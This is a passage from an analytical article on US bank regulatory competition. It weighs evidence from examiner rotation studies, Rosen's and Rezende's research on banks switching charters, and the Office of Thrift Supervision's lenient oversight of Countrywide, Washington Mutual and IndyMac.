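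Bill Haraf, California's commissioner of financial institutions, argued that a bank's condition can change in the 12 to 18 months between a state examination and a federal one. Amit Seru, who co-wrote the study, replied that such changes would not produce a difference in the same direction for 15 years. Seru's reply is more convincing, since a bank can just as easily get worse between a federal examination and the next state one. A similar answer applies to the complaint in the letter that agencies sometimes change a rating between examinations, as they often did in the financial crisis. These rating changes probably made it harder to tell which agency was responsible for some downgrades after 2008, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

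The letter's best argument is that a harsher rating is not necessarily a more accurate one. Examiners have to use judgment, and a state examiner may know about local conditions that a federal examiner misses. Columbia SIPA/Bank Policy Institute's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a summary from a conference on bank regulation, offers some support for this. It describes research in which ratings contained more information when examiners were closer to the bank. But being closer to a bank is not the same as being a state examiner, and knowing a bank well can also make it harder to give it a low rating.

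The Conference of State Bank Supervisors called the suggestion that banks had captured their state supervisors insulting and unsupported. The authors had described their evidence as far from conclusive, and Seru acknowledged the same to Rehm. Later versions of the paper dropped the claim.

Haraf also objected to who had done the research. Two of the four authors, Sumit Agarwal and David Lucca, worked at the time for the Federal Reserve Banks of Chicago and New York, and the Federal Reserve is one of the agencies compared. Haraf feared that people who wanted a single bank supervisor would use the results to argue for one. Seru answered that the study needed collaborators with access to the confidential ratings, and that the Federal Reserve had not influenced the text.

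The study has a real conflict of interest, because its finding makes the authors' employer look good. State supervisors said they could not challenge the analysis because they lacked similar access to the ratings. But the gap is just as large for the FDIC, which employed none of the authors, and one of the study's public critics was the president of a Federal Reserve Bank. A study of the same records by an outside team would settle the matter better than either argument.

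### What strict supervision does to a weak bank

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) used the same rotation to study what happens to banks that have a strict examiner at the start of a crisis. Two of its three authors also work for Federal Reserve Banks, so the first study still lacks an outside check.

Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) looked at about 3,600 state banks that qualified for rotation before Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. If the state had done a rotating bank's last examination, the bank was due for a federal one next, whatever its condition. Before the crisis, banks due for a federal examination and banks due for a state one had nearly identical average ratings (1.58) and capital (11 percent of assets), according to slides the researchers presented at Columbia University in February 2026.

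Which agency examined a bank first mattered for years. A bank whose rating fell to 3 left the rotation and was examined more often, and overstretched agencies concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled. The table compares banks with at least one federal examination in the 18 months after Lehman's collapse to banks with none. The loan figures come from the Columbia slides.

| Outcome, 2008 to 2013 | Average | Effect of a strict start |
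|---|---|---|
| CAMELS rating | 2.05 | 0.22 points worse |
| Bank faced public enforcement action | 18% | 5.7 percentage points more likely |
| Bank failed | 3.4% | 3.2 percentage points more likely |
| Time from Lehman's failure to closure, failed banks only | 962 days | 432 days sooner |
| FDIC's loss, as a share of a failed bank's assets | 22% | 9.2 percentage points lower |
| Growth in lending | 14% | 5.8 percentage points lower |

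The effect on ratings was more than twice the usual gap between federal and state examiners. Examiners' standards therefore matter most when many banks are in trouble, which is also when Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were most lenient.

Strict supervision made more banks fail because failure is usually a supervisor's decision. Of 557 commercial banks that failed after 2000, all but 28 failed on a Friday, the FDIC's preferred day for closing banks. Examiners also help create the grounds for closure. If they make a bank write down its doubtful loans, its reported capital falls, and low capital gives regulators the legal authority for their toughest enforcement. Banks with strict examiners reported slightly less capital even though they paid out less to shareholders.

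In the crisis, a strict examiner made failure more likely, which complicates the earlier finding that lenient states had more bank failures. Both could be true if lenient examiners let weak banks grow in good years and strict ones close them in bad years. But it seems at least as likely that local recessions caused both the failures and the leniency. If so, the comparison between states is poor evidence that lenient examiners cause banks to fail.

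The estimated saving to the FDIC is also uncertain, because it rests on only 116 failed banks and is barely statistically significant. It is a saving per failure, so strict supervision could still cost the FDIC more in total. Suppose, roughly in line with the estimates, that 2 in 100 banks fail under lenient supervision and cost the FDIC 29 percent of their assets each, while 5 in 100 fail under strict supervision and cost 20 percent each. If all the banks are the same size, the total cost is 58 percent of one bank's assets under lenient supervision and 100 percent under strict supervision. Strict supervisors may close some banks that would have survived, and those healthier banks would lower the average loss per failure. Correia and colleagues list this among the possible reasons for the lower cost per failure, along with faster closure and smaller dividends.

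Strictness also hurt borrowers. Some of the lost loans would probably have gone to customers who could not have repaid, but lending to ordinary businesses, which defaulted less often in the crisis, also fell. Correia and colleagues conclude that some temporary leniency can be the best policy in a crisis, but do not claim to know whether the stricter approach was better for society overall.

They also cite Costello and co-authors (2019), who found that banks with stricter supervisors more often correct financial reports they have already filed. Agarwal and a different team (2024), whom they cite too, found that ratings depend partly on the individual who leads the examination. Tomy (2026), who discussed the Columbia paper at the conference, saw the extent and effect of examiners' discretion as the theme it shared with another paper presented there. If individuals within an agency differ a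 good deal, a bank that changes agency in search of leniency may still get a strict examiner.

### Assigned examiners are not chosen ones

The rotation shows only that state and federal examiners differ in leniency. It is not evidence of regulator shopping, because banks did not choose who led each examination, or of catering, because the difference could exist without either side changing its standard.

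It is also weak evidence of what most banks would gain by switching. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC were about equally tough, so a state bank that swapped one for the other would not expect a better rating. A national bank that took a state charter would be examined by the state half the time and by a federal agency the other half, instead of by the OCC. It is unclear whether that would help, because when Agarwal and colleagues added national banks and thrifts to their sample, the estimates for the OCC and the OTS were so imprecise that either agency could have been clearly harsher or clearly milder than the states.

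The closest the study came to evidence of shopping was a correlation. States whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones also gained more state banks, both new ones and ones that had moved in. Lenient supervision may have attracted them, but a state with a fast-growing economy would attract new banks anyway. The study controlled for the number of banks already in the state, but not for economic growth.

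## What happens to a bank when it changes regulator?

Richard Rosen found that banks tend to earn more after changing regulator, and concluded that switching mostly does good. Banks that switch also tend to get better ratings than would be expected from their accounts, according to Marcelo Rezende, who concluded that a bank can improve its rating just by moving. Unlike the banks under rotation, the banks in these studies chose their new examiners, so the results are more relevant to regulator shopping but harder to interpret.

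### Who switches, and why

In Rosen's 2005 data, an average of 85 banks a year, or about 0.7 percent, changed federal regulator. The rate peaked at 1.6 percent in 1995, when the limits on interstate branching were being lifted. Approval for a switch typically takes 15 to 30 days, unless the new regulator wants to examine the bank first.

An early version of Rosen's 2003 article shows the direction of 1,522 switches between 1983 and 1999. The numbers come from Rosen's 2001 draft.

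| Old regulator | To the OCC | To the Federal Reserve | To the FDIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC | – | 162 | 336 |
| Federal Reserve | 78 | – | 106 |
| FDIC | 391 | 449 | – |

National banks switched to state charters 498 times and state banks switched to national charters 469 times, so banks did not all see the same charter as the more lenient one. But the OCC, which supervises national banks, oversaw only about a third of all banks, so a national bank was more than twice as likely to switch as a state bank.

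The largest flow of banks, from the FDIC to the Federal Reserve, probably had little to do with leniency. Those banks kept their state charters, and Agarwal and colleagues found the two federal agencies about equally tough. Whalen (2002), in *Charter Flips by National Banks*, suggested that the motive was to reduce the number of supervisors. The Federal Reserve already supervises bank holding companies, so a company that moves its state bank there has one fewer federal supervisor.

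Whalen worked for the OCC and could use its confidential ratings, which Rosen did not have. He followed 2,298 national banks (coincidentally also Rosen's count of switches) from 1994 to 2001, and 110 of them left for a state charter. Banks with worse ratings were more likely to leave, except those in so much trouble that another regulator would hesitate to take them. A poor management score or a formal enforcement action also made leaving more likely.

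This is the best statistical evidence that some banks move to escape an examiner's bad opinion. It doesn't show that their new examiners thought better of them, and Whalen noted that supervisors might also push troublesome banks out. Bank Director's *Is the Grass Greener?* counted almost 300 departures from national charters since 2000. It suggested a similar motive, since some OCC orders required much more capital than other regulators had asked of comparable state banks.

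More recent cases involve motives other than ratings. New York Community Bancorp applied in 2021 to buy another lender, Flagstar, and waited a long time for an answer while the FDIC was its federal regulator. It then went to the OCC, which quickly approved both a national charter and the purchase, according to the consultancy Federal Financial Analytics (2024). The faster approval doesn't show that the OCC was too lenient, since two agencies could apply the same standard at different speeds. The bank was in trouble by early 2024, but it had also bought what was left of the failed Signature Bank by then, so its trouble is weak evidence of leniency too.

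A bank can change its charter without changing its regulator. Ponce Financial, a New York thrift company, applied in 2024 to become a commercial bank under its existing regulator, the OCC, because the new charter suited its business better. Bank Director's *Does Your Bank's Charter Align With Its Strategy?* also quotes an adviser who sees about as much interest in moving to a national charter as in leaving one.

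### Rosen's case that switching does good

In a 2005 study, Rosen tested whether banks that switch regulators earn more without becoming more likely to fail. He left out switches that followed mergers, because the cost of combining two banks can reduce profits for years. He compared the remaining banks with similar ones that never switched, over the five years before and after the move. From the year before the switch to five years after it, annual profit rose by 0.09 percent of assets relative to the comparison banks. For a bank with $100 million in assets, that is about $91,000 a year on top of about $930,000.

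The evidence on risk was mixed. Switchers ended up with less capital, by 0.46 percentage points of assets, but their profits were no more erratic for their size. Within five years, 1.5 percent of them had failed, compared with the 1.8 percent that Rosen's model predicted from their accounts at the time of the switch.

The gain in profits was 0.21 percent of assets for banks that switched in 1992 or later and roughly zero for those that switched between 1977 and 1991. When Rosen looked at each year's switchers separately, he found a clear break between 1991 and 1992.

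That helps explain why his first study of the subject reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Regulatory competition*, Rosen (1997) found that banks that switched between 1980 and 1993 did worse than similar banks that stayed. According to American Banker's *Research Scan*, he suspected that their managers were hiding bad news or taking excessive risks, and wanted examiners who didn't know the bank. The 2001 draft also found that returns fell in the two years after a switch during the 1980s. So Rosen's favourable view of switching depends heavily on the 1990s, when banking as a whole was doing well.

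He bases his view that banks switched to change strategy, or to escape examiners who wanted a quiet life, on changes in the banks' loans and risk. The 2001 draft sorted each bank's loans into seven types and added up how much each type's share had changed over two years. Compared with banks in the middle, the odds of switching were about 30 percent higher for the quarter of banks that had changed most and about 30 percent lower for the quarter that had changed least. Banks whose risk had risen or fallen sharply also switched more often, which fits the quiet-life theory better than ordinary caution.

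Banks that switched tended to move to the agency whose banks already did more of the kind of lending they were expanding. Those expanding consumer lending tended to go to the OCC, those expanding commercial lending to the Federal Reserve, and those expanding construction lending to the FDIC. This pattern fits the theory that regulators specialise.

Whalen doubted the quiet-life part of Rosen's explanation. The measure assumes that a shift into home mortgages gives examiners as much trouble as a shift into construction loans, which is implausible. And if examiners were putting their own convenience first, those at the OCC should have done so less, because the OCC depends on fees from the banks they would annoy. But the estimates for the OCC and the FDIC were almost the same. Whalen concluded that the measure might be picking up something else. His point about fees holds only if OCC examiners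 think about the agency's budget, and many may not. The evidence for specialisation, the other half of Rosen's explanation, is stronger.

### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

A bank that is about to improve may also be more likely to switch, in which case it would have improved without switching. Suppose that 100 banks have a rating of 3, and that 33 of them are recovering and would get a 2 from any examiner at the next examination. Ten of the recovering banks change charter, and none of the others do because no new regulator will accept them. All ten get a better rating, compared with 23 of the 90 banks that stayed, or 26 percent. Switching appears to improve ratings, even though it had no effect and every examiner applied the same standard.

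Banks' later results can also make switching look worse than it is, if the banks switched because they knew of trouble that examiners hadn't found yet. Rosen's comparison with similar banks removes only the differences that appear in the accounts. It would miss, for example, a bank's existing plan for a profitable new line of business, which might have raised its earnings under the old regulator too.

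### Rezende's use of fees

Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, asked whether a bank can improve its chance of a supervisory rating of 1 or 2 by moving between a national and a state charter. He used examinations from 1993 to 2012 of banks with $20 million to $500 million in assets. In the raw figures, banks that switched in either direction received a 1 or 2 more often than banks that did not switch.

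| Charter a year earlier | Rated 3 to 5 if the bank kept it | Rated 3 to 5 if the bank switched |
|---|---|---|
| National | 11.8% of 18,264 examinations | 6.3% of 288 examinations |
| State | 13.0% of 67,549 examinations | 3.1% of 98 examinations |

Among national banks with a rating of 3, about a third of those that stayed got an upgrade at the next examination, compared with two thirds of those that changed regulator. When Rezende controlled for each bank's accounts, size and previous rating, switching to a state charter still cut the chance of a bad rating from 12 percent to 5 percent, and switching to a national charter cut it from 13 percent to 4 percent.

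To deal with the remaining self-selection, he used supervisory fees, which can make banks switch but have nothing to do with how sound they are. In New York in 2012, for example, a bank with $49 million in assets would have paid the state about $13,000 a year and the OCC about $30,500. The state's fee jumped at $50 million, so a bank with $51 million would have paid the state about $36,700 and the OCC about $31,300. The two banks should be about equally sound, but the state charter is cheaper for the smaller bank and the national charter is cheaper for the larger one. If banks that have a fee reason to switch end up with better ratings, the switch is probably the cause.

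Real fees rise when a bank's rating is bad, which would spoil the method. Rezende therefore calculated what each bank would have paid if fees depended only on its assets. He then estimated two equations together, which amount to this:

tendency to switch = accounts, size and last rating + α × fee gap + unknown factors

tendency to get a bad rating = accounts, size and last rating + γ × (1 if the bank switched) + unknown factors

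In the model, γ is the effect of switching, and the unknown factors behind switching can be correlated with those behind bad ratings. For national banks the correlation was about 0.5, so banks that were more likely to switch for unknown reasons were also more likely to get bad ratings. Once the model allowed for this, the estimated benefit of switching grew, and the chance of a bad rating fell almost to zero for switches in both directions.

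### How far to trust the estimate

The method assumes that, between banks of the same size, fees affect ratings only by making banks switch regulator. This assumption could be wrong. Fees pay for examiners, so an agency that charges banks of a certain size more might also examine them more thoroughly. Managers who hold a bank just below a fee threshold may differ from managers who let it grow. Rezende allowed for size with a flexible smooth curve, but size might affect ratings in ways that the curve misses. He also had only the states' 2013 fee schedules and applied them to all 20 years, although he knew that some had changed.

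A more serious problem is that the estimate depends less on the fees than one would hope. A model of this type can produce an estimate without any data on fees, by assuming that the unknown factors follow a bell curve. When Rezende swapped one measure of fees for another, the result hardly changed. He concluded that the larger effect came mostly from the form of the model, though the fees did make the estimates more precise. It would therefore be unwise to take "almost zero" literally.

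The number of switchers with bad ratings is also very small. The 6.3 percent in the table represents 18 examinations, compared with the 34 expected at the rate for banks that stayed. The 3.1 percent represents three examinations, compared with about 13 expected. These gaps are large enough to take seriously, but a few unusual banks could change the estimates a lot.

Rezende's evidence from bank failures doesn't depend on the fee method. If banks that switch regulator get flattering ratings, they should fail more often than other banks with the same rating. Among banks rated 1 at the end of 2006, those that had changed charter in the previous four years were about three times as likely to fail by 2012. Among those rated 2, recent switchers were about 50 percent more likely to fail. In a larger model covering 1998 to 2012, which also controlled for differences in the banks' accounts, recent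 switchers were 2.7 times as likely to fail in a given year as other banks with the same rating (0.74 percent compared with 0.27 percent).

This supports the claim that switchers' ratings were too good, but Rezende warned that it isn't proof, because examiners do not design ratings to predict failure. It also doesn't show that switching made the banks fail, since they may have been riskier all along.

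### Can both be right?

| | Rosen, 2005 | Rezende |
|---|---|---|
| Switches | 1977–2003, between any two federal regulators | 1993–2012, between national and state charters |
| Main outcome | Profit and failure | Rating and failure |
| Failure compared with | What the bank's accounts predicted at the switch | Banks with the same rating |
| Result | Higher profit after 1991, no extra failures | Better ratings, more failures |

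The different definitions of a switch explain little of the difference in findings, since Rosen got much the same results when he counted only changes of charter. The difference in the outcomes measured matters more. A bank could enter a profitable new business under a new regulator, as Rosen thinks, and also get a rating of 2 that its old examiner would have refused. Its rating would then be too good even though its profits had really improved.

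Rosen and Rezende disagree about failures mostly because their data cover different periods. Rosen's failure data end in 2004, before the financial crisis. Of the banks that switched between 1992 and 2001, 0.17 percent failed within five years. With about a thousand switches in that period, that is at most two banks. Almost any bank could survive those years, so they were a poor test of whether switchers were taking hidden risks. Rezende's data include the crisis, so they deserve more weight on this question.

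The higher profits may also partly reflect leniency. Agarwal and colleagues found that the same banks reported fewer bad loans and higher returns under state examiners than under federal ones. A bank that moves to a more lenient examiner could therefore report a higher profit without earning any more. Leniency is unlikely to explain all of a gain that lasted five years, because a bank can't put off admitting losses forever, but Rosen's measure can't separate real gains from lenient reporting.

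### A lenient welcome or a lost memory?

A new regulator might rate an incoming bank too highly because it wants to supervise the bank (catering), or because it lacks what the old examiners had learned over several visits. A bank could exploit either one. Agencies may also weigh the same weaknesses differently, and each bank finds the agency least concerned about its particular weaknesses.

Ratings improved after switches in both directions, so the explanation can't simply be that one charter is always softer. If it were, banks leaving that charter would have got worse ratings.

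One of Rezende's less noticed results suggests that knowledge about a bank is lost when it changes regulator. State banks that took a national charter were much less likely to get a 3, but they were also less likely to get a 1: only 16 percent did, compared with 36 percent of those that stayed. Most got a 2, the most common rating. An examiner who doesn't know a bank well might settle on that rating, whereas an agency trying to please its new banks would presumably give more 1s. But a 1 benefits a bank little more than a 2 does, so an agency could also please a bank by sparing it a 3.

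Three banks that failed in 2009 show how differently a change of regulator can go. Vineyard Bank moved to a national charter in 2006 after the OCC examined it and gave it a rating of 2. An OCC official later told auditors that the agency had not known about some of the steps the bank's previous regulators had taken to address its problems, and that knowing about them would have affected the rating.

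Silverton Bank looks more like a case of leniency. The OCC found significant weaknesses when it examined the bank before its conversion in 2007, but let it keep its rating of 2. The OCC did its next full examination 17 months after the previous one, although the limit was 12 months, and lowered the rating straight from 2 to 5. Treasury auditors thought the OCC should have delayed the conversion until the bank had dealt with the weaknesses. It's unclear from the record whether the OCC was trying to win the bank or was just slow.

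Colonial Bank is the clearest case of apparent regulator shopping. It changed regulator three times in 11 years. In 2008 it left the OCC for a state charter while the OCC was preparing to downgrade it, and the OCC believed it left because of the downgrade.

Rezende wrote that his results are consistent with regulators competing for banks, but that more research is needed to show that competition is the cause. His comparison could also understate the effect of competition. If an agency rates its existing banks too generously so that they won't leave, the group he compared the switchers with includes those inflated ratings, and the switchers' advantage looks smaller than it is.

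## Did the Office of Thrift Supervision win lenders by promising light supervision?

The best-known accusation of catering concerns the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). In its last years the agency advertised a light regulatory burden and took the mortgage lender Countrywide from a rival supervisor. It also oversaw Washington Mutual, whose failure was the largest of any bank in US history, and IndyMac, whose failure was one of the costliest. There is strong evidence that the OTS was lenient, but it is much less clear that it was lenient to win or keep business.

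### An agency that lived on its thrifts

Congress created the OTS in 1989, during a crisis in which hundreds of thrifts failed. The law required thrifts to keep most of their assets in mortgage lending, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' report on a two-year bipartisan inquiry that ended in 2011. The OTS got no money from Congress, so it depended on fees from thrifts.

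The number of thrifts had been falling for decades. There were about 12,000 savings institutions in the 1920s, and by 2007 the agency oversaw 831, according to the Office of Thrift Supervision's *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2007* (2007). But the combined assets of the thrifts it oversaw had risen by more than 55 percent in five years, to $1.57 trillion, and a few very large thrifts held much of that.

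Washington Mutual supplied 12 to 15 percent of the agency's fee revenue from 2003 to 2008, according to *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), by the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General. At 2008 fee levels, that is $32 million to $40 million a year. The OCC lost only 2 percent of its budget when Chase Manhattan left in 1995.

The OTS had also gone years without hiring. By late 2007 it had just over 1,000 employees, nearly 14 percent more than in August 2005, so it must have had about 900 then. Those 900 employees supervised a much larger industry than the agency had overseen a few years before.

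The agency's leaders promoted the thrift charter. According to the Austin American-Statesman, then-director James Gilleran said in a 2004 speech that the goal was to give thrifts "a wide breadth of freedom from regulatory intrusion". His successor, John Reich, sent staff to banking conferences with an information booth. In the 2007 annual report, the agency offered a "business-oriented approach" with "a minimum of burden on the industry", and its southeastern office described twice-yearly "customer service" calls to thrift managers.

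Some of this evidence is weaker than it seems. A 2003 photograph highlighted by ProPublica shows Gilleran holding a chainsaw next to a leader of the FDIC and representatives of the banking industry. The FDIC had little fee income to gain from pleasing banks, so the picture is better evidence of the political mood in Washington than of competition for business. The annual report also says that the Office of Thrift Supervision made a subprime lender repay a large number of borrowers. And a lighter burden can mean less paperwork rather than lower standards, as defenders of competition hope.

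### Countrywide changes its charter

Countrywide announced in November 2006 that it would give up its national bank charter and become a thrift. The OTS approved the change, which took effect in March 2007. Under the national charter, which Countrywide had held since 2001, the OCC supervised its bank and the Federal Reserve supervised the parent company. After the change, the OTS supervised both.

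Angelo Mozilo, Countrywide's chief executive, said that the company would be better off with a single regulator and that the OTS's focus on housing suited its business, according to National Mortgage News. Both reasons are plausible, because Countrywide was mainly a mortgage lender and other banks had changed charter to have fewer supervisors.

American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006) reported two more reasons that outsiders suggested at the time. The first was that federal thrifts could ignore many state lending laws. The OCC was about to defend a similar power for national banks' subsidiaries in the Supreme Court, and it might lose. The second was that the OTS might be more lenient. Six weeks earlier, the federal agencies had jointly issued guidelines on riskier kinds of mortgage. The guidelines were the same for every agency, so any advantage had to come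 from how examiners applied them, and people in the industry expected the OTS to apply them with more restraint. One thrift executive called the agency "a little more relaxed", while a lobbyist for community banks said instead that it understood the business better.

The OTS had good reason to want Countrywide. Earlier in 2006, Citigroup had decided to move $174 billion in assets from thrift charters to its national bank, and Capital One had announced a similar move. Countrywide would bring $88.9 billion in assets. It would also pay fees worth about 5 percent of the agency's budget, according to the Campaign for America's Future (2008), which summarized a Washington Post investigation.

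*Regulator failed to rein in banks' risky practices* (2008), a reprint of the Post's investigation, reports that Countrywide felt under pressure from its existing regulators and that the OTS promised it more flexible oversight of its mortgage lending. Scott Polakoff, the agency's senior deputy director, said that Countrywide was told not to expect easier treatment.

These two accounts could both be true, because an official could offer flexibility and also warn that standards would stay the same. Polakoff had an obvious reason to deny any promise, but "flexible" is vague, and a company could have read more into it than the official intended. The expectation of lighter treatment is better established than the promise, because American Banker reported that expectation before Countrywide had moved and before anyone was looking for someone to blame.

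Leniency may have attracted to the OTS a lender whose main business was risky mortgages, but it was clearly not enough to keep every big bank. In the same year, the OTS lost two larger lenders, Citigroup and Capital One, to the supposedly stricter OCC.

### Washington Mutual: hundreds of findings and a steady 2

The OTS was already Washington Mutual's main supervisor, so the question is whether the agency supervised the bank leniently to keep it, rather than to attract it from another regulator.

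In 2005 the bank's managers shifted from ordinary fixed-rate mortgages towards riskier loans, partly to compete with Countrywide. They estimated that a subprime loan earned more than seven times the margin of a fixed-rate one. The bank relied heavily on "option" mortgages, which let a borrower pay less than the interest due and add the rest to the debt. For 73 percent of these loans, it took the borrower's word for their income. In 2007 it had 14 employees overseeing more than 34,000 outside mortgage brokers.

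OTS examiners complained about the bank's checks on borrowers year after year, and they spent more and more time there. The table combines figures from the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General. The last column is the FDIC's private estimate of the danger to its insurance fund, from A (low) to E (serious).

| Examination | OTS staff hours | Findings | Findings in the most serious class | CAMELS rating | FDIC's risk grade |
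|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 17,825 | 148 | 25 | 2 | B |
| 2004 | 22,838 | 116 | 11 | 2 | B, then B/C |
| 2005 | 29,545 | 64 | 11 | 2 | B/C |
| 2006 | 30,784 | 45 | 3 | 2 | B/C |
| 2007 | 31,521 | 68 | 1 | 2 | B/C, then C |
| 2008 | 31,273 | 104 | 16 | 3, then 4 | D, then E |

A shortage of examiners therefore doesn't explain what happened at this bank. Examiners' hours rose by three quarters between 2003 and 2007, while the number of findings in the most serious class fell from 25 to one. Some of that drop may reflect real improvement, since the examiners thought the bank's checks on its better borrowers had become satisfactory by 2007, but the loans were getting riskier.

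The inspectors general list 545 findings by the OTS over six years. Only 67 were in the most serious class, and another 380 were less serious but still required the bank to fix something. The Senate investigation, however, is often quoted as saying that the OTS found over 500 serious deficiencies between 2004 and 2008, and The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* repeats that figure.

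The examiners said they kept the rating at 2 because the bank was making money and borrowers were still paying. But under the agency's own handbook, profits and low losses were not enough if a thrift was taking large credit risks. The inspectors general found it "difficult to understand" how the rating had lasted so long.

The OTS took no formal action over safety before the bank failed, although it issued a formal order about money-laundering controls in 2007. After lowering the bank's rating to 3 in February 2008, it asked the board for a resolution to address the bank's problems, which the bank's own regulatory relations officer drafted. Two OTS managers objected that the draft required no specific corrections, but the regional director accepted it. A second informal agreement followed in September, after the bank had persuaded the agency to drop an outside review of its board, and the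 OTS closed the bank eighteen days later.

### Keeping the FDIC out

The FDIC would have had to pay insured depositors if Washington Mutual failed, and it estimated that a liquidation would likely cost about $41.5 billion. Under a 2002 agreement between the agencies, the FDIC needed the OTS's permission to send in extra examiners. It also had to show that the bank posed a heightened risk, but it needed access to the bank to assess that risk.

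The FDIC asked for access every year from 2005 to 2008. In 2006 the OTS refused, then partly relented two months later. In 2007 it let FDIC examiners in but kept them from reviewing the home loan files, their main concern. In 2008 the FDIC wanted a rating of 4, but the OTS insisted on a 3 until a week before the bank failed.

The FDIC's record casts some doubt on the apparent explanation that the OTS was protecting a valued client. Until 2008, FDIC officials agreed that 2 was the right rating because the risks had not yet turned into losses, and the FDIC had almost no fee income at stake. They had not seen the loan files, which makes their agreement weaker evidence, but it still suggests that an honest examiner could have given the bank a 2.

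The Senate investigators put more weight on the agency's attitude. Reich had called Washington Mutual his "biggest constituent", according to InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu*. Ronald Cathcart, the bank's chief risk officer, who had also worked at banks under the OCC and under Canada's supervisor, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the OTS was "much more light-handed". Such first-hand comparisons are rare, but the three regulators were supervising different banks, and a risk officer at a failed bank has reason to blame its regulator.

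Reich told the Senate that WaMu failed because of a run in which depositors withdrew $16.4 billion after Lehman Brothers collapsed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says*. The run did determine when the bank failed. The inspectors general thought losses on its loans would eventually have used up its capital, but they also called it speculative to conclude that earlier enforcement would have saved it.

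### IndyMac and the backdated capital

IndyMac grew from about $5 billion in assets in 2000 to over $30 billion in early 2008, mostly by making or buying mortgages with little proof of income and selling them to investors. When investors stopped buying in 2007, it was left with $10.7 billion of loans it could not sell. Its failure in July 2008 cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $10.7 billion as well, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009).

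The OTS supervised IndyMac much as it had supervised Washington Mutual. IndyMac kept a rating of 2 from 2002 until early 2008, and the OTS took no enforcement action of any kind until June 2008. Until 2007, the agency did not examine the division that bought loans in bulk, although IndyMac's own auditors had reported problems there in 2005.

The events of May 2008 are harder to defend. The outside auditor had proposed changes to IndyMac's accounts that would have pushed its capital on 31 March below the 10 percent needed to count as "well capitalized". A thrift below that level needed the FDIC's permission to take brokered deposits, which are large sums that middlemen place wherever they can get a good rate. IndyMac had $6.9 billion of them.

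On 9 May, IndyMac's chief executive asked the OTS's western director whether the thrift could count new money from its parent company as if it had arrived by 31 March. The director agreed. The parent paid in $50 million that day, and IndyMac backdated $18 million of it, just enough to stay above the capital threshold. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009) describes the call and identifies five other thrifts that backdated capital. The OTS's senior deputy director ordered the backdating at one of them. The agency allowed it at three others and made only one thrift reverse the entry.

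International Business Times' *U.S. bank regulators directed capital backdating* reported an OTS spokesman's view that the transactions would have been acceptable if the parent companies had signed a promise to pay before the quarter ended, so the cases depended on "a piece of paper in a file". But no such paper existed at IndyMac, and the parent's board had meant the money for the following quarter. Reich himself concluded that IndyMac should not have counted it.

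The backdating shows leniency, but it is poor evidence that the OTS was trying to attract or keep lenders. By May 2008 IndyMac was so weak that another regulator was unlikely to accept it, so the OTS had little reason to fear losing it. The director, Darrel Dochow, more likely hoped to keep a failing thrift alive. He had been among the Washington regulators who resisted closing Lincoln Savings, a notorious failure of the 1980s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulator takes heat over IndyMac*.

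### Would these lenders have failed anyway?

The Cato Institute objects that the firms at the center of the crisis did not choose their regulators. It cites the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, and Northern Rock in Britain. Lehman supports the objection less well than the others because it owned a thrift that the OTS supervised, though the thrift was not its main business.

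These cases are good evidence against the claim that regulator shopping caused the financial crisis, but they don't show whether the OTS was lenient, or why.

Cato also points out that thrifts specialize in mortgages, so more of them would fail in a housing crash under any supervisor. A simple count of failures by agency is therefore nearly useless for comparing supervisors. The specialization is less of an excuse for particular lenders, because the law required thrifts to make mortgages but didn't require them to lend without checking borrowers' incomes.

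Comparing federal thrifts with state-chartered ones avoids part of the problem. In September 2008 the share of home loans in arrears was more than four times as high at federal thrifts, according to the Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction* (2009). The center was campaigning for a new consumer agency. The comparison is also rough, because federal thrifts included very large lenders that lent heavily in California and Florida, where the crash was severe. Lenders that wanted to take risks may also have preferred a federal charter because it freed them from state laws.

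The timing of Countrywide's switch mostly supports Cato. The company had been making risky loans for years under the OCC and the Federal Reserve, and the mortgage market collapsed only a few months after it joined the OTS. No supervisor could have undone those loans in that time. But Cato goes too far in calling Countrywide's thrift a very small part of its balance sheet, because the bank that converted held $88.9 billion of the company's $195 billion in assets.

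### Were fees the reason?

The OTS doesn't seem to have been more lenient with Washington Mutual, its largest payer, than with IndyMac, which was about a tenth of the size. Both kept a rating of 2 until early 2008, and the OTS acted against Washington Mutual three months sooner. These are only two cases, but they count against the idea that the OTS gave Washington Mutual special treatment to protect its own income. They don't rule out a gentler policy towards all thrifts, which an agency would need if it wanted a reputation for light supervision.

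Other agencies made similar mistakes. The Treasury Office of Inspector General found that the OCC had been slow to enforce corrections at three national banks that failed. The OCC is also funded by fees, but the Federal Reserve isn't, and the Fed still took 14 years to write mortgage rules that Congress had asked for. 6abc's *US diluted loan rules before crash* (2008) reported that the agencies also spent nearly a year on the 2006 mortgage guidelines and dropped the toughest proposals after heavy lobbying. Much of the OTS's leniency probably came from the optimism common in a housing boom.

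An examiner who believed the loans were sound had no need to keep the FDIC away from the files, and optimism about house prices doesn't explain backdating capital. Those decisions suggest that officials were too close to the thrifts or too protective of their own authority. Fees could have encouraged both, but the inspectors general did not name them as a cause, and the Senate investigators said only that conflicts of interest "may have" made the agency less willing to act.

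The case partly supports the accusation. The OTS had a strong financial reason to please large thrifts and advertised a light regulatory burden, and Countrywide joined it when people in the industry expected easier treatment there. Countrywide was probably shopping for a lenient regulator, though it had other reasons to move. It is plausible but unproven that the OTS catered to lenders, and the switch did little to cause Countrywide's collapse.

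### The end of the agency

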